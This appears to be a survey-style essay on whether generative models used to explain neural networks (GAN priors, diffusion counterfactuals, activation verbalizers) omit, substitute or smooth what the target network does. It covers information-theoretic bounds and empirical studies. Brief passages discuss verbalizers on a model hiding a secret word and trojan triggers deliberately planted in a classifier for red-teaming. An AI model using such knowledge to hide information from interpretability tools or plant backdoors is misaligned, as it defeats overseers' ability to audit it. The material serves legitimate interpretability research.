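# Is interpretability limited by the generative models used to explain networks?

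## Where generative models are used in explaining a network

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to work out what a neural network has learned and why it produces the outputs it does. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure tunes on a large body of data until the outputs are good. Engineers write the training procedure but not the method the finished network uses to recognise a tumour or complete a sentence, and reading the parameters one by one does not reveal that method. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out that this is odd for a science, because researchers know every number in the system exactly and can change any of them at will, yet still cannot say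 how it works.

Many interpretability methods use a second learned model to explain the network under study, called the *target network* here. A *generator* is any learned model that produces images, text or internal states as part of an explanation method. It may draw an image that strongly excites one part of the target network, or write an English sentence about what that part responds to. But a generator has its own training data, biases and blind spots, and these can affect the explanation. This raises the questions of how much of the explanation is about the target network, and whether people can learn more about that network this way than the generator can express.

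### Activations, and what an explanation should deliver

When a network processes an input, each layer hands a list of numbers to the next. Such a list is an *activation*. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, the text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token has its own running list of numbers, the *residual stream*, which every layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the work of one layer as a sum, which in words is:

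state after the layer = state before the layer + attention output + MLP output

The attention part mostly moves information between tokens. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part transforms the information at each token separately. Each layer only adds to a token's state, so the state at any depth is the token's initial encoding plus everything earlier layers have added. In Llama 8B, a fairly small open model, each state is a list of 4,096 unlabeled numbers.

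A natural first step is to look at single neurons, each of which has one number as its activation. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Feature Visualization* (Distill, 2017) shows one that responds to two types of animal face and also to car bodies. Researchers therefore often study directions in the space of activations instead, usually with a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE). This model rebuilds an activation as a sum of a few learned directions, called features, which tend to have narrower meanings than neurons.

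Barez and colleagues use the example of a claim that a certain neuron stands for the colour blue. For the claim to hold, the neuron should be strongly active on the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere, and raising or lowering its activation by hand should push the network's output towards or away from blue things. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two ways an explanation can fit a network. It can predict the same outputs, or its intermediate steps can match the network's intermediate activations. Only the second, closer match makes it "explanatorily faithful".

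People also have to be able to use the explanation. Barez and colleagues suggest measuring this by how much more accurately a person predicts the network's behaviour on new inputs with the explanation than without it. Generative models are very good at producing explanations that are easy to understand, but such explanations can still be unfaithful to the network. Barez and colleagues complain that current practice tends to reward persuasive explanations over faithful ones.

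### Why researchers bring in a generator

The obvious way to picture what a neuron in an image classifier responds to needs no second model. Starting from random noise, one computes for every pixel whether making it slightly brighter would raise the neuron's activation, adjusts all the pixels accordingly, and repeats this many times. According to *Feature Visualization*, the result is "a kind of neural network optical illusion", an image full of fine, meaningless patterns that excites the neuron strongly but shows a person almost nothing about what the neuron responds to. Careful tuning of the step size does not fix this.

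To get readable pictures, researchers have to restrict the search. A mild restriction is to blur the image a little at each step, or to require that it still excite the neuron after a small shift or rotation. A much stronger one is a learned prior, a model of what real photographs look like. This is typically a generative adversarial network (GAN), whose generator G turns a short code z into a realistic picture. If a(x) is the neuron's activation on image x, the researcher looks for the code z that maximises a(G(z)) instead of the image x that maximises a(x). This gives the most photorealistic results, but the search can never produce an image outside the range of G, and the article warns that it may be unclear what came from the network and what came from the prior.

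The difficulty with text is the number of features to describe. Early researchers inspected neurons by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length. An SAE on a large model yields far too many features to inspect this way. At one minute per feature, a million features would take one person about eight years of full-time work. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) used a language model to write descriptions for millions of features across several target networks.

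### What generators produce: inputs, text and activations

Feature visualization and counterfactual images both use a generator to make *inputs* for the target network. If a classifier labels a brain scan healthy, a doctor or auditor may want to see what would have to change in the scan for the classifier to label it diseased. Most methods make these counterfactual images with a GAN or a diffusion model, the latter of which turns noise into an image in small steps. One method, StylEx, trains a separate image generator for the classifier under study. *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) lists common problems with such generators, including missing objects and inherited biases.

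Generators that write *text* come in two types. An *explainer* is a language model that sees examples of when a neuron or feature is active and writes a label for it. *Automated Interpretability*, course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), describes a method that OpenAI's interpretability team published in 2023, in which another model, the simulator, predicts the neuron's activations from the label alone, and the label is scored by how accurate the prediction is. A *verbalizer* instead receives the activation itself and describes it in words, with or without training for the task. In the Patchscopes method, for example, researchers insert the activation into a language model's processing at a placeholder in a prompt and read what the model writes next. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents autoencoders that pair a verbalizer with a *reconstructor*, which turns the description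 back into an activation.

Human labellers make somewhat independent mistakes, but Barez and colleagues warn that a single explainer with a systematic error can repeat it in every feature it labels.

Errors are hardest to see in generative models that produce *activations*. An SAE, for example, outputs a reconstruction of an activation, and whatever it fails to reconstruct is missing from its list of features. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trains a diffusion model on one billion residual-stream activations to learn what normal ones look like. People can see when a generated image looks odd, but a slightly wrong activation goes back into the target network during an experiment without anyone looking at it directly.

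Some systems combine several generative models. MAIA, an automated research agent that Atkinson and Feucht also cover, uses a language model to plan experiments on a neuron in an image network, an image generator (Stable Diffusion) to make test pictures, another generator to edit them, and a second copy of the language model to describe them. A gap in any of these models' abilities can affect the final description.

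### Methods that use almost no generator

A *linear probe* is one of the smallest learned models. It multiplies the activation h by a set of weights W, adds a constant b, and turns the result into a prediction: ŷ = g(Wh + b), where g converts raw scores to probabilities for classification tasks. Researchers fit W and b on labelled examples, such as activations from sentences with and without a negation. If the probe does well on new sentences, the activation contains the information and a weighted sum is enough to extract it. A probe can only predict labels the researcher chose. But because it is trained, it can rely on something that only correlates with the property, as word frequency does with part of speech. Its success also doesn't show that later layers of the network use the information.

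Switching a unit off, or *ablation*, tests whether the network uses that unit. The researcher replaces the unit's activation with zero or with its average, runs the rest of the network as usual, and measures how much performance drops. Barez and colleagues define a necessity score as 1 minus the ratio of performance with the unit off to normal performance. If accuracy drops from 90% to 30%, the score is 1 − 0.30/0.90, or about 0.67. They recommend comparing this with the effect of switching off random components of the same size. Apart from the choice of replacement value, everything in the result comes from the target network.

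Even counterfactual images can be made without a generative model. In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) start from a scan that the classifier labels as diseased and find a minimal set of pixels sufficient for that label. They then shift a patch of the healthy scan towards those pixel values until its label flips. The result may not resemble any real disease, which they accept because their aim is to audit the classifier, not to simulate the disease.

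A probe tests only for a property somebody has already thought of, and an ablation shows that a unit matters without showing what it represents. A generative model can propose hypotheses about what units represent, and can do so a million times.

### Omission, substitution and smoothing

An explanation can omit something because the generator cannot produce it. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) measured a case of this with verbalizers trained on the activations of a model hiding a secret word. The verbalizers often failed to name the very word that had been present throughout their training. A linear probe could still find the word inside them, so the information had reached the verbalizers.

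In *substitution*, the generator fills the explanation with its own knowledge instead of the target network's. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, found that when the verbalizer contained information that the target network lacked, it tended to answer from that information. Because this error comes from the generator's own knowledge, a more capable generator is not necessarily less prone to it.

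*Smoothing* means that the generator moves something unusual towards what is typical in its training data, as when autocorrect changes the surname Smyth to Smith. Luo and colleagues use smoothing to repair activations that an experiment has pushed out of the normal range. This seems useful, but smoothing could also change an activation that was unusual because the network was doing something unusual, which is often the case an auditor cares about most.

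A reader usually cannot tell from the explanation alone that any of this has happened. The sketch looks like a complete face.

### Four meanings of "capacity", and two versions of the question

People who say that a generator's capacity limits an explanation can mean quite different things by the word.

- What the generator can *express*. A GAN has a fixed range of pictures, and a language model has the words of a language. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that networks have concepts which existing human words do not fit, and that people will need to coin new ones.
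- What it *knows*, meaning the facts and associations stored in its parameters.
- What *data* it saw. This overlaps with knowledge but is not the same, as Bersia and Gaintseva's verbalizers show: the secret word was in their training data from start to finish, and what they learned was not to report it.
- What its training *rewarded*. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) raises the worry that a verbalizer whose reward depends on rebuilding the activation may learn to identify the activation without describing it, much as a cloakroom ticket identifies a coat.

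The distinction matters because the remedies differ. More training data will not help a generator whose objective rewards the wrong thing, and a larger language model has more facts but still writes in English.

The claim that generators limit interpretability has a weak form and a strong form. In the weak form, explanations tend to omit or distort whatever the generator cannot express, has not learned, was never shown or was not rewarded for reporting. Kelly and colleagues make a version of this claim about images. They say that when a generator is involved, it is hard to tell whether a counterfactual reflects the classifier's decision boundary, what the generator has learned as a normal image, or quirks of the search. Better checks could in principle reduce this contamination.

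In its strong form, the claim is that the generator's ability limits what anyone can understand about the target network. This needs a further argument, because a limit on what a generator can express does not by itself limit what people can learn through it. People type new discoveries on keyboards that have only about a hundred keys and contain no knowledge. In a(G(z)), the generator G fixes which images are available, but the target network's response a determines which of them scores highest, and that selection carries information that was not in the generator.

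Interpretability might also be limited for reasons unrelated to generative models. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations, depends on a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, that humans can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise. If the conjecture is false, a person using only probes and ablations would face the same limit. The shortage of words that Hewitt and colleagues describe applies to human labellers as much as to language models.

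Finally, Luo and colleagues report that their model of activations gets steadily better with more computing power, and becomes more useful for interpretability as it improves. The strong form could therefore be true of any single generator but false for interpretability as a whole, since researchers can train a better one.

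## What theory says an explanation can carry

### Inputs a generator cannot produce

Take a network small enough to write on one line. It has three inputs and computes f(x) = x1 + 3·x3, so the third input matters most and the second does not matter at all. A researcher who doesn't know the formula studies the network through a generator G, which turns a code (z1, z2) into the input (z1, z2, 0). Perhaps the third input was zero throughout the generator's training data. Whatever the code, the output is then

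f(G(z)) = z1 + 3·0 = z1

The researcher searches for codes that raise the output, finds that only z1 has any effect, and concludes that x1 matters and x3 does not. A longer or better search gives the same answer.

At each step, the search computes how strongly the output depends on each input, which is (1, 0, 3), and multiplies this by how far each input moves when the code changes. The third input never moves, so the search multiplies the 3 it has already computed by zero.

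The same holds for any generator. The *range* of G is the set of inputs it can produce. Two networks that agree on this range give identical results in every search through G, however much they differ elsewhere. This is why the researcher could not tell x1 + 3·x3 from x1 − 50·x3. A more capable generator has a larger range and lets the researcher distinguish more networks, but the argument still applies to inputs outside that range.

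This doesn't matter if x3 is always zero in practice, because the explanation then predicts the output perfectly. If x3 can be nonzero, a single test input from outside the range, such as (0, 0, 1), is enough to expose the problem, since the network outputs 3 and the explanation predicts 0.

### The data processing inequality

For generators that describe activations, information theory has a similar limit. *Mutual information*, written I(A;B), is the number of bits by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B, on average. Suppose a target network hides one of 1,024 equally likely words. Finding the word T takes ten yes-or-no questions, so it is worth 10 bits. The network produces an activation H, and a generator turns H into an explanation Z:

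T → H → Z

If the generator's only access to the target network is the activation H, its description Z can't carry more information about T than H does. This is the *data processing inequality*, I(T;Z) ≤ I(T;H). Suppose the activation narrows the 1,024 words down to a group of 16, such as cities. It then carries 6 of the 10 bits, and no description of it can carry more, however capable the model that writes the description.

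*Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026) explains this in terms of individual messages. Information disappears when different messages turn into the same message, and new information appears when one message can turn into several. Smoothing loses information because two unusual activations end up with the same ordinary description, and no reader can work out which one it came from. Substitution adds information. If an activation only narrows the word to a city, the generator may write that the word is "Paris" and add a sentence about the Seine. This makes the text longer and more specific, but the extra detail comes from the generator's own knowledge and would be the same for a network hiding "Lima", and the guess is right one time in 16.

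So the inequality doesn't prevent substitution, because it limits how much of the text can be about T but not how much else the generator writes.

It also leaves researchers several ways to learn more. A second prompt produces a second activation, which may contain the missing 4 bits. Changing the network's internal state and observing the effect gives new data about T. Researchers can also use several generators. In the toy example, one that produces (0, z2, z3) would find the coefficient 3 that G missed. But even together, the two generators would miss the last term if the network computed x1 + 3·x3 + 5·x1·x3, because one always sets x3 to zero and the other always sets x1 to zero.

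The inequality also assumes that H is the only connection between the generator and the target network. A generator that starts as a copy of the target network, or that trains on its outputs, already has information about it that did not come through H.

### Information a reader can use

If a description can never contain more than the activation does, it may seem pointless to write one. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use encrypted messages to show why it isn't. By the standard measure, an encrypted message has as much information as the plain text, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. For everyone else it is nearly worthless. They therefore define information relative to a family V of predictors that an observer is able to use:

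usable information = best achievable error in predicting Y without X − best achievable error with X

Decrypting a message raises its usable information from about zero. A verbalizer can do the same for a list of 4,096 numbers by turning it into a sentence a person can read. Xu and colleagues describe this as breaking the data processing inequality, which seems too strong. *Data Checklist* (2024) more carefully explains that processing creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use.

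The fraction of variance explained (FVE), the usual score for reconstructed activations, is a measure of usable information. Xu and colleagues prove that for an observer limited to linear predictions with errors of a fixed size, usable information equals the variance explained, up to a scale factor. A low FVE can therefore mean that the explanation is poor, or only that the model reading it is poor.

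### What a weak reconstructor misses

In a natural language autoencoder, the model reading the explanation is the reconstructor. A bound that goes back to Barber and Agakov, in *The IM Algorithm* (2003), shows how its weakness affects the measurement. Write Ent(H) for the entropy of the activations, meaning the uncertainty about them before anyone reads an explanation. Then

I(H;Z) ≥ Ent(H) + E[log q(h|z)]

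Here q(h|z) is the probability that the reconstructor gives to the true activation h after reading the explanation z, and E is the average over many activations and explanations. The exact mutual information is the same expression with the true probability p(h|z) in place of q(h|z). No other probabilities score higher on average than the true ones, so using q never raises the result. *Improving Mutual Information Estimation with Annealed and Energy-Based Bounds* (2023) gives the shortfall as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from p to q, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

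For example, suppose there are four equally likely activations, so Ent(H) is 2 bits, and every explanation identifies its activation exactly. The explanations then contain the full 2 bits, but the bound depends on how well the reconstructor decodes them. If it decodes them perfectly and assigns the true activation probability 1, the bound is 2 + 0 = 2 bits. With the same explanations, a poor reconstructor that assigns it probability 1/2 gives a bound of 1 bit. The bound is 0 at probability 1/4 and −2 bits at 1/16.

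A high value is therefore good evidence that the information is there, but a low value is weak evidence that it is missing. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) apply the bound to natural language autoencoders in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. They construct a case in which a true and informative explanation earns no reward because the usual reconstructor can represent only one central direction for each explanation.

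As *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) points out, the bound can be computed only if the entropy of the activations, Ent(H), is known, and for real activations it usually isn't. Researchers can still compare two verbalizers on the same activations, since Ent(H) is the same for both, but the difference may only show that the reconstructor handles one writing style better.

### How many bits fit in a paragraph

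The length of an explanation also limits how much information it can carry. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most log2(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits, so 500 tokens convey at most about 8,300 bits. Lek and colleagues cap their explanations at 150 tokens, or at most about 2,500 bits. An activation in Llama 8B, stored as 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, takes up about 65,500 bits. Ordinary prose conveys far less than the maximum because most of its words are fairly predictable.

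This limit may not matter much for a single activation, even though it looks severe. Once the network is fixed, the activation depends only on the text up to that token. If that text is 300 tokens long, an explanation could quote it, and anyone able to run the network could then compute the activation exactly. The quote would contain all the information in H but no privileged information, since all of it was in the input. We can't use a count of bits to tell such an explanation from a real account of what the network is doing.

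Coining new words, as Hewitt and colleagues propose, would not raise this limit much either. Doubling the vocabulary adds only one bit per token, or 500 bits to the 8,300. If new words help, they will do so by making the right distinctions quick to express, which increases usable information.

Storing the whole of Llama 8B takes 128 billion bits, since it has about 8 billion parameters at 16 bits each. A million 500-token explanations can hold at most 8.3 billion bits.

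### Explanations simpler than the network

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation as a simpler function that predicts the network's output. Rao measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes a function, and proves that an explanation simpler than the network by more than a small constant must give a different answer on at least one input. An explanation that agreed with the network on every input would be the same function, so it would have the same complexity.

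But an excellent explanation can still get one answer wrong. Rao has a stronger result for random functions, which have no pattern to find. For nearly all random functions of n yes-or-no inputs, every sufficiently short explanation is wrong on at least a quarter of the 2^n possible cases. Rao states this for explanations of up to almost 2^n bits, though the counting in the proof works only up to about 0.18·2^n. Trained networks, however, are not random functions. They do well on new data because they have picked up regularities, which make short explanations possible.

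An explanation of a network near one particular input is much shorter. If the output varies there by less than the acceptable error, a single number is enough. Rao argues that explanations of larger neighbourhoods are nearly as short, but does not count the bits needed to store the different values across them.

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, bring in how good the network is at its task. Let Q(y|x) be the probability that the model gives to output y on input x. Someone with a completely faithful explanation of these probabilities can specify any y with a code of about −log Q(y|x) bits, which is short when the model finds y likely. The explanation and the code together are a recipe for producing y from x, so they cannot be shorter than the shortest possible recipe, C(y|x). Up to small terms,

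−log Q(y|x) + length of the explanation ≥ C(y|x)

If the task is complex, C is large on average. If the model is also good, the code is short, so the explanation has to be long. Suzuki and Wang conclude that people should give up on complete faithfulness and explain the parts that matter for the application. They acknowledge that C is practically impossible to compute for a real task, so the inequality does not give a minimum length for any actual network.

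Both results apply to human experts as much as to generative models, and both concern explanations of everything a network does. Most questions people ask about a network are much smaller; the hidden word, for example, took only 10 bits.

### Finding an explanation and checking it

A weak tool might be able to check an explanation that it could never have found. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied the difficulty of finding *circuits*, groups of neurons that reproduce some behaviour of a network on their own. For a single input, finding a circuit below a given size is NP-hard, even in shallow networks, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Checking a proposed circuit on that input is much easier, because it only requires running the circuit and comparing its output with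 the network's.

Checking a claim about all inputs is also hard, because it requires ruling out every possible counterexample. With a 100,000-token vocabulary, there are 10^500 possible texts of 100 tokens. Adolfi and colleagues prove that queries about all inputs differ in complexity from queries about specific inputs, and place some queries in a class above NP, where even checking a proposed answer can be infeasible. These are worst-case results for multi-layer perceptrons, so the queries may be easier to answer for a particular trained network.

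A proof can cover all inputs without running the model on each one. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small one-layer transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, with an average accuracy of 0.9992. By inspecting the weights, the researchers found that the network gives a number about 3.4 times more attention for each step up in its size, and copies the number it attends to most. They used this interpretation to write shorter proofs of a lower bound on accuracy.

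| Proof | What it uses of the interpretation | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | nothing | about 140 trillion | 0.999 |
| Cubic | the network splits into separate paths | about 34 million | 0.953 |
| Sub-cubic | all of it | about 2 million | 0.702 |

Each proof consists of a calculation of the number b from the network's weights and an argument that, for any weights, b never exceeds the true accuracy. The interpretation only guides the choice of calculation. A wrong interpretation lowers b, but the guarantee still holds. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general version, a verifier program that takes the weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound on performance, so the explanation could come from an untrusted language model.

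This supports the idea that a weak tool can certify what it could not have found, but so far only on a very small scale. The proof has to assume the worst about whatever the interpretation leaves unexplained. When Gross and colleagues did this separately for several matrices in a one-layer network that picks the largest of four numbers, the combined worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee useless.

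Checking is also worse at catching omissions than errors. In the toy network, the claim that raising x1 by 1 raises the output by 1 is true and passes every test. Barez and colleagues describe the same problem in real networks: an analysis can correctly identify a component that retrieves facts about Paris and miss other components that contribute to the same answer. To catch the omission in the toy network, one has to test the stronger claim that the output equals x1, using inputs that G did not make, because the claim always holds on G's inputs. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites evidence that, in practice, circuits can look faithful on the inputs researchers used to find them and fail on others, and that paraphrasing the prompts can change which circuit a discovery method finds. A failed test on (0, 0, 1) shows that the explanation is incomplete, but someone still has to identify x3 as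 the missing variable.

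## Explaining image classifiers with generated images

In the toy network, the formula shows that the generator missed x3. A network that classifies photographs has no such formula, so researchers need other ways to find out what a generator adds or leaves out. Some compare its images with real photographs. Others build a known flaw into a classifier and test whether people can find it from the generated images.

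### The image that most excites a neuron

In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) searched a generator's input codes for the one whose image most activates a given neuron. They had trained the generator to reconstruct photographs from the activations they produce in one of the later layers of CaffeNet, an image classifier. The training rewarded images that were close to the original, that produced similar activations, and that a second network could not tell from real photographs.

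The search then works like the one over pixels, except that it adjusts the code z. In each round, G draws a picture from the code, the target network processes the picture, and backpropagation, the calculation that also trains neural networks, shows how to change the code to raise the neuron's activation. The parameters of both networks stay fixed throughout. The full objective is to find the code that maximises

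a(G(z)) − λ‖z‖

where ‖z‖ is the size of the code and λ is a small weight (0.005). Nguyen and colleagues also keep every number in the code within limits that they take from real photographs. Both rules pull the search towards ordinary pictures, on top of the limit that G's range already sets.

Real photographs that excite the neuron would be easier to collect, but they can be ambiguous. A photograph of a lawn mower on grass does not show whether the neuron responds to the mower or the grass. Nguyen and colleagues argue that if an image made from scratch for the lawn mower neuron contains grass, we can be more confident that the neuron has learned to respond to grass. But a generator that has mostly seen lawn mowers on grass might draw grass even if the neuron does not respond to it.

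The researchers tested whether the generator was replacing what neurons had learned with features of normal photographs. They trained three new networks, each on 1,000 normal classes of images and 1,000 altered ones. The altered images were cut into quarters and shuffled for the first network, had their colour channels swapped for the second, and were blurred for the third. The same generator, which had learned from normal photographs, then produced cut-up objects, wrong colours and washed-out details for the neurons trained on the altered classes, and mostly normal pictures for the others. So it did not simply make every image look like a normal photograph. But the alterations were large and affected every image in a class, so the test doesn't show whether a small or rare pattern would survive. The researchers also judged the results by eye.

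The pictures were also best when the target network was CaffeNet itself. They were worse for GoogLeNet, and worse still for ResNet, whose design is even less like CaffeNet's. A poor picture can therefore mean that the generator suits the network badly, and a good one may partly reflect what the generator had already learned from CaffeNet. A clear picture is also not necessarily more accurate. Nguyen and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best-looking pictures, and found no correlation between how recognisable a picture was and how strongly it excited its neuron.

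### Why counterfactual images need a prior

Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, give the usual objective for making a counterfactual image. For an original image x and a desired label y′, find the image x′ that minimises

λc · L(f(x′), y′) + λd · d(x′, x)

Here L is a loss that is low when the classifier f gives x′ the label y′, d is the distance between the two images, and the weights λc and λd set how much each term counts.

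This objective does not require x′ to look like anything. Theobald, Pennerath and colleagues (2022), in *Clarity*, minimised it for a classifier of handwritten digits, starting from a 5 and aiming for a 1. They got a noisy image that resembled no digit, and many of their dozens of other attempts also failed, although they had trained the classifier to resist such noise. The same objective produces *adversarial examples*, images with tiny changes that fool a classifier. Theobald and colleagues explain that the training images of each digit form an isolated island in the space of all possible images. There are no training examples between the islands, so the classifier's boundary can run anywhere there, and the search usually crosses it at a meaningless point.

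The usual remedy is to search over codes instead of pixels:

λc · L(f(G(z)), y′) + λd · d(G(z), x)

The search still has no term for realism, but every candidate must now be an image that G can generate, and this is how the prior enters. Theobald and colleagues found the results less noisy, but one search for a 1 still ended at an arbitrary symbol that the classifier labelled 1 with at least 99% probability. They got better digits by training the classifier itself on the generator's codes, but this method cannot explain a classifier that already exists.

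### Objects that GANs leave out

In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) measured how much generators leave out. They ran 10,000 images from each of several GANs and 10,000 real photographs through a segmentation network, which assigns every pixel to one of 336 kinds of object. They then combined the differences in how much area each kind of object covers into a single distance. For three GANs trained on bedrooms, the distance was 428.4 for the weakest, 85.2 for the next and 22.6 for the best, StyleGAN. Two samples of real bedrooms differ by 5.57, so even StyleGAN's distance was about four times what sampling error would explain. Its images had too few doors, wardrobes and people.

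They then searched, for each individual photograph, for the closest image that the later layers of the GAN could draw from any internal state. This search was more than 99% accurate on the GAN's own images, so an object missing from the reconstruction of a real photograph was almost certainly one the GAN could not draw. The church GAN left out large human figures completely and continued the scene as if nobody were there. The bedroom GAN turned a dining table with a white tablecloth into something like a bed with a white sheet.

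Viewers of a counterfactual image could at least notice a blurred or deformed person, but they would see no sign that a person had been left out. Rarity in the training data does not fully explain such omissions. Bau and colleagues note that the church GAN neglected people even though people are more common than fountains in its training photographs.

Image generators have improved a great deal since 2019, but an average improvement may not include the detail that a particular classifier uses. The StylEx method, which *Explaining in Style* introduced in 2021, deals with this by training a GAN for one classifier. An encoder first turns a real image x into a code. The generator receives this code together with the classifier's output C(x), and has to rebuild the image as x′. Its training loss is a sum of four parts:

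loss = realism + smoothness of the generator + accuracy of the rebuilt image + KL(C(x′) ‖ C(x))

The last part is the new one, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the classifier's outputs on the rebuilt image and on the original. It penalizes the generator for losing anything that affects the classifier.

A procedure called AttFind then searches for the attributes that most affect the classifier's output. It moves each of the generator's internal style settings up and down on many images and picks the one that raises the probability of the desired class most on average. It sets aside the images for which this change has a large enough effect and repeats the search on the rest. For a classifier that judges how old a face looks, every participant in a user study used the word "glasses" to describe the top attribute.

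*Explaining in Style* (2021) also reports results without the classifier-specific training. The table gives the share of 1,000 images whose label flipped when up to ten attributes were changed.

| Classifier | Ordinary GAN | Classifier-specific GAN |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Perceived age | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Cats or dogs | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Species of wild cat | 18.9% | 66.7% |
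| Healthy or sick leaves | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Eye disease in retina scans | 0.0% | 100% |

The special training made almost no difference for faces, but it was essential for retina scans, because the ordinary GAN generated only healthy eyes and so could not show the disease. I think the retina result is the clearest case of omission and the clearest evidence that omission can be repaired.

However, the extra penalty compares only the classifier's outputs, so a generator could in principle satisfy it by drawing a different sign of disease that gives the same score. The repair also requires training a new GAN for every classifier.

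### Diffusion models and small patterns

Most newer methods use a diffusion model, which does not need retraining for each classifier. Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, describe the steps of an influential one, DiME. The program adds noise to the original image up to a chosen level and then removes the noise in small steps. The classifier cannot handle noisy images, so at each step the program first makes a clean version of the current image and computes on it how the pixels should change. The average of the next, slightly less noisy image is then

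μ − Σ · (λc∇Lc + λ1∇L1 + λp∇Lp)

In this formula, μ is the image that the diffusion model would move to on its own, and Σ is the variance of the step. The three terms in brackets are the directions that would increase the classifier's loss, the pixel distance from the original and the perceptual distance from the original, and the minus sign moves the image the opposite way. The generator's prior therefore enters every step through μ, and the classifier can only shift the image away from μ.

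Diffusion models can smooth an image in two ways. Noise destroys fine detail first, and the model redraws that detail from what it learned in training. Many programs also run the model on a compressed version of the image. Farid and colleagues do this and use a decoder to fill in the fine detail, which they consider unimportant. That detail may well be unimportant to a person, but a classifier can depend on it.

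Farid and colleagues also filter the classifier's influence directly. At every step and for each small region, they measure the angle between the change given by the classifier's gradient and the difference between the diffusion model's predictions with and without the desired label. This difference shows what the diffusion model associates with that label. If the angle is larger than a threshold, they set the classifier's contribution to zero for that region.

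In a test on 10,000 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, 98.4% of the counterfactuals flipped the label without the filter. With the filter, 83.1% did for a diffusion model trained on ImageNet classes and 84.4% for one that takes text prompts. The filter made the first model's images clearly more realistic, lowering FID, a measure of distance from real images, from 21.7 to 14.0. The text model's FID with the filter was 21.0, hardly better than without it.

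About one flip in seven thus depended on changes that the diffusion model did not associate with the new label. Some of these were surely adversarial noise that would never occur in a real photograph. But the filter can't distinguish such noise from a small pattern that the classifier uses in real photographs, because it only checks whether the diffusion model associates a change with the new label. If a classifier has learned something about sheep that the diffusion model has not, the explanation will leave it out. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) likewise prunes the classifier's gradient before a diffusion model makes the final image.

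### Social biases and attributes that change together

Farid and colleagues warn that social biases in large diffusion models may show up in the counterfactuals and mislead people about the classifier, but they don't estimate the size of this risk. Suppose most of the nurses in a generator's training images are women. When the generator is used to turn a photograph of a man into one that a classifier labels "nurse", it may change the man's sex along with his clothes. An auditor could then conclude that the classifier associates nursing with women when the association came from the generator.

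Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, show a related effect in faces. They use a pretrained GAN, which may have learned from different photographs than the classifier, and train a small network to change one attribute at a time, though other attributes change too. They see this as an advantage, since attributes do occur together in real faces. But they also compute the probability that changing each attribute would flip the classifier's decision, for example from "attractive" to "not attractive" when a face becomes balder. If the balder faces also look older, part of the effect of age counts as an effect of baldness.

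He and Gori (2026), in *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis*, leave the classifier out altogether. Their method learns which features differ between two sets of images, such as scans of patients and of healthy people, and swaps only those features. They present its lower sensitivity to the classifier's biases as a strength. That helps in studying the disease, but someone auditing the classifier needs to see those biases.

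Weng and colleagues use a generator in a way that makes its errors easier to contain. To test whether a chest X-ray classifier relies on a shortcut, such as the presence of a pacemaker, they have a diffusion model remove the pacemaker from each image and use a mask to restore the original pixels wherever the change is small. They then measure how much the classifier's confidence changes. To check the procedure, they built training sets in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the positive images contain the shortcut, so the effect should be largest at 100%. The researcher supplies the hypothesis and the generator only has to make one edit, though it still has to draw a convincing chest without a pacemaker.

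### Planted triggers

For an ordinary classifier, nobody knows the correct explanation in advance. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, got around this by planting 12 *trojans* in a ResNet-50. A trojan is a rule, learned from deliberately altered training data, that links a trigger to a wrong label. There were four of each of three types:

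- A small patch pasted into the image. A smiley emoji, for instance, made the network answer "bullfrog".
- A style applied to the whole image, such as the texture of elephant skin, which led to "ice cream".
- An object that occurs naturally in the photograph, such as a fork, which led to "cicada".

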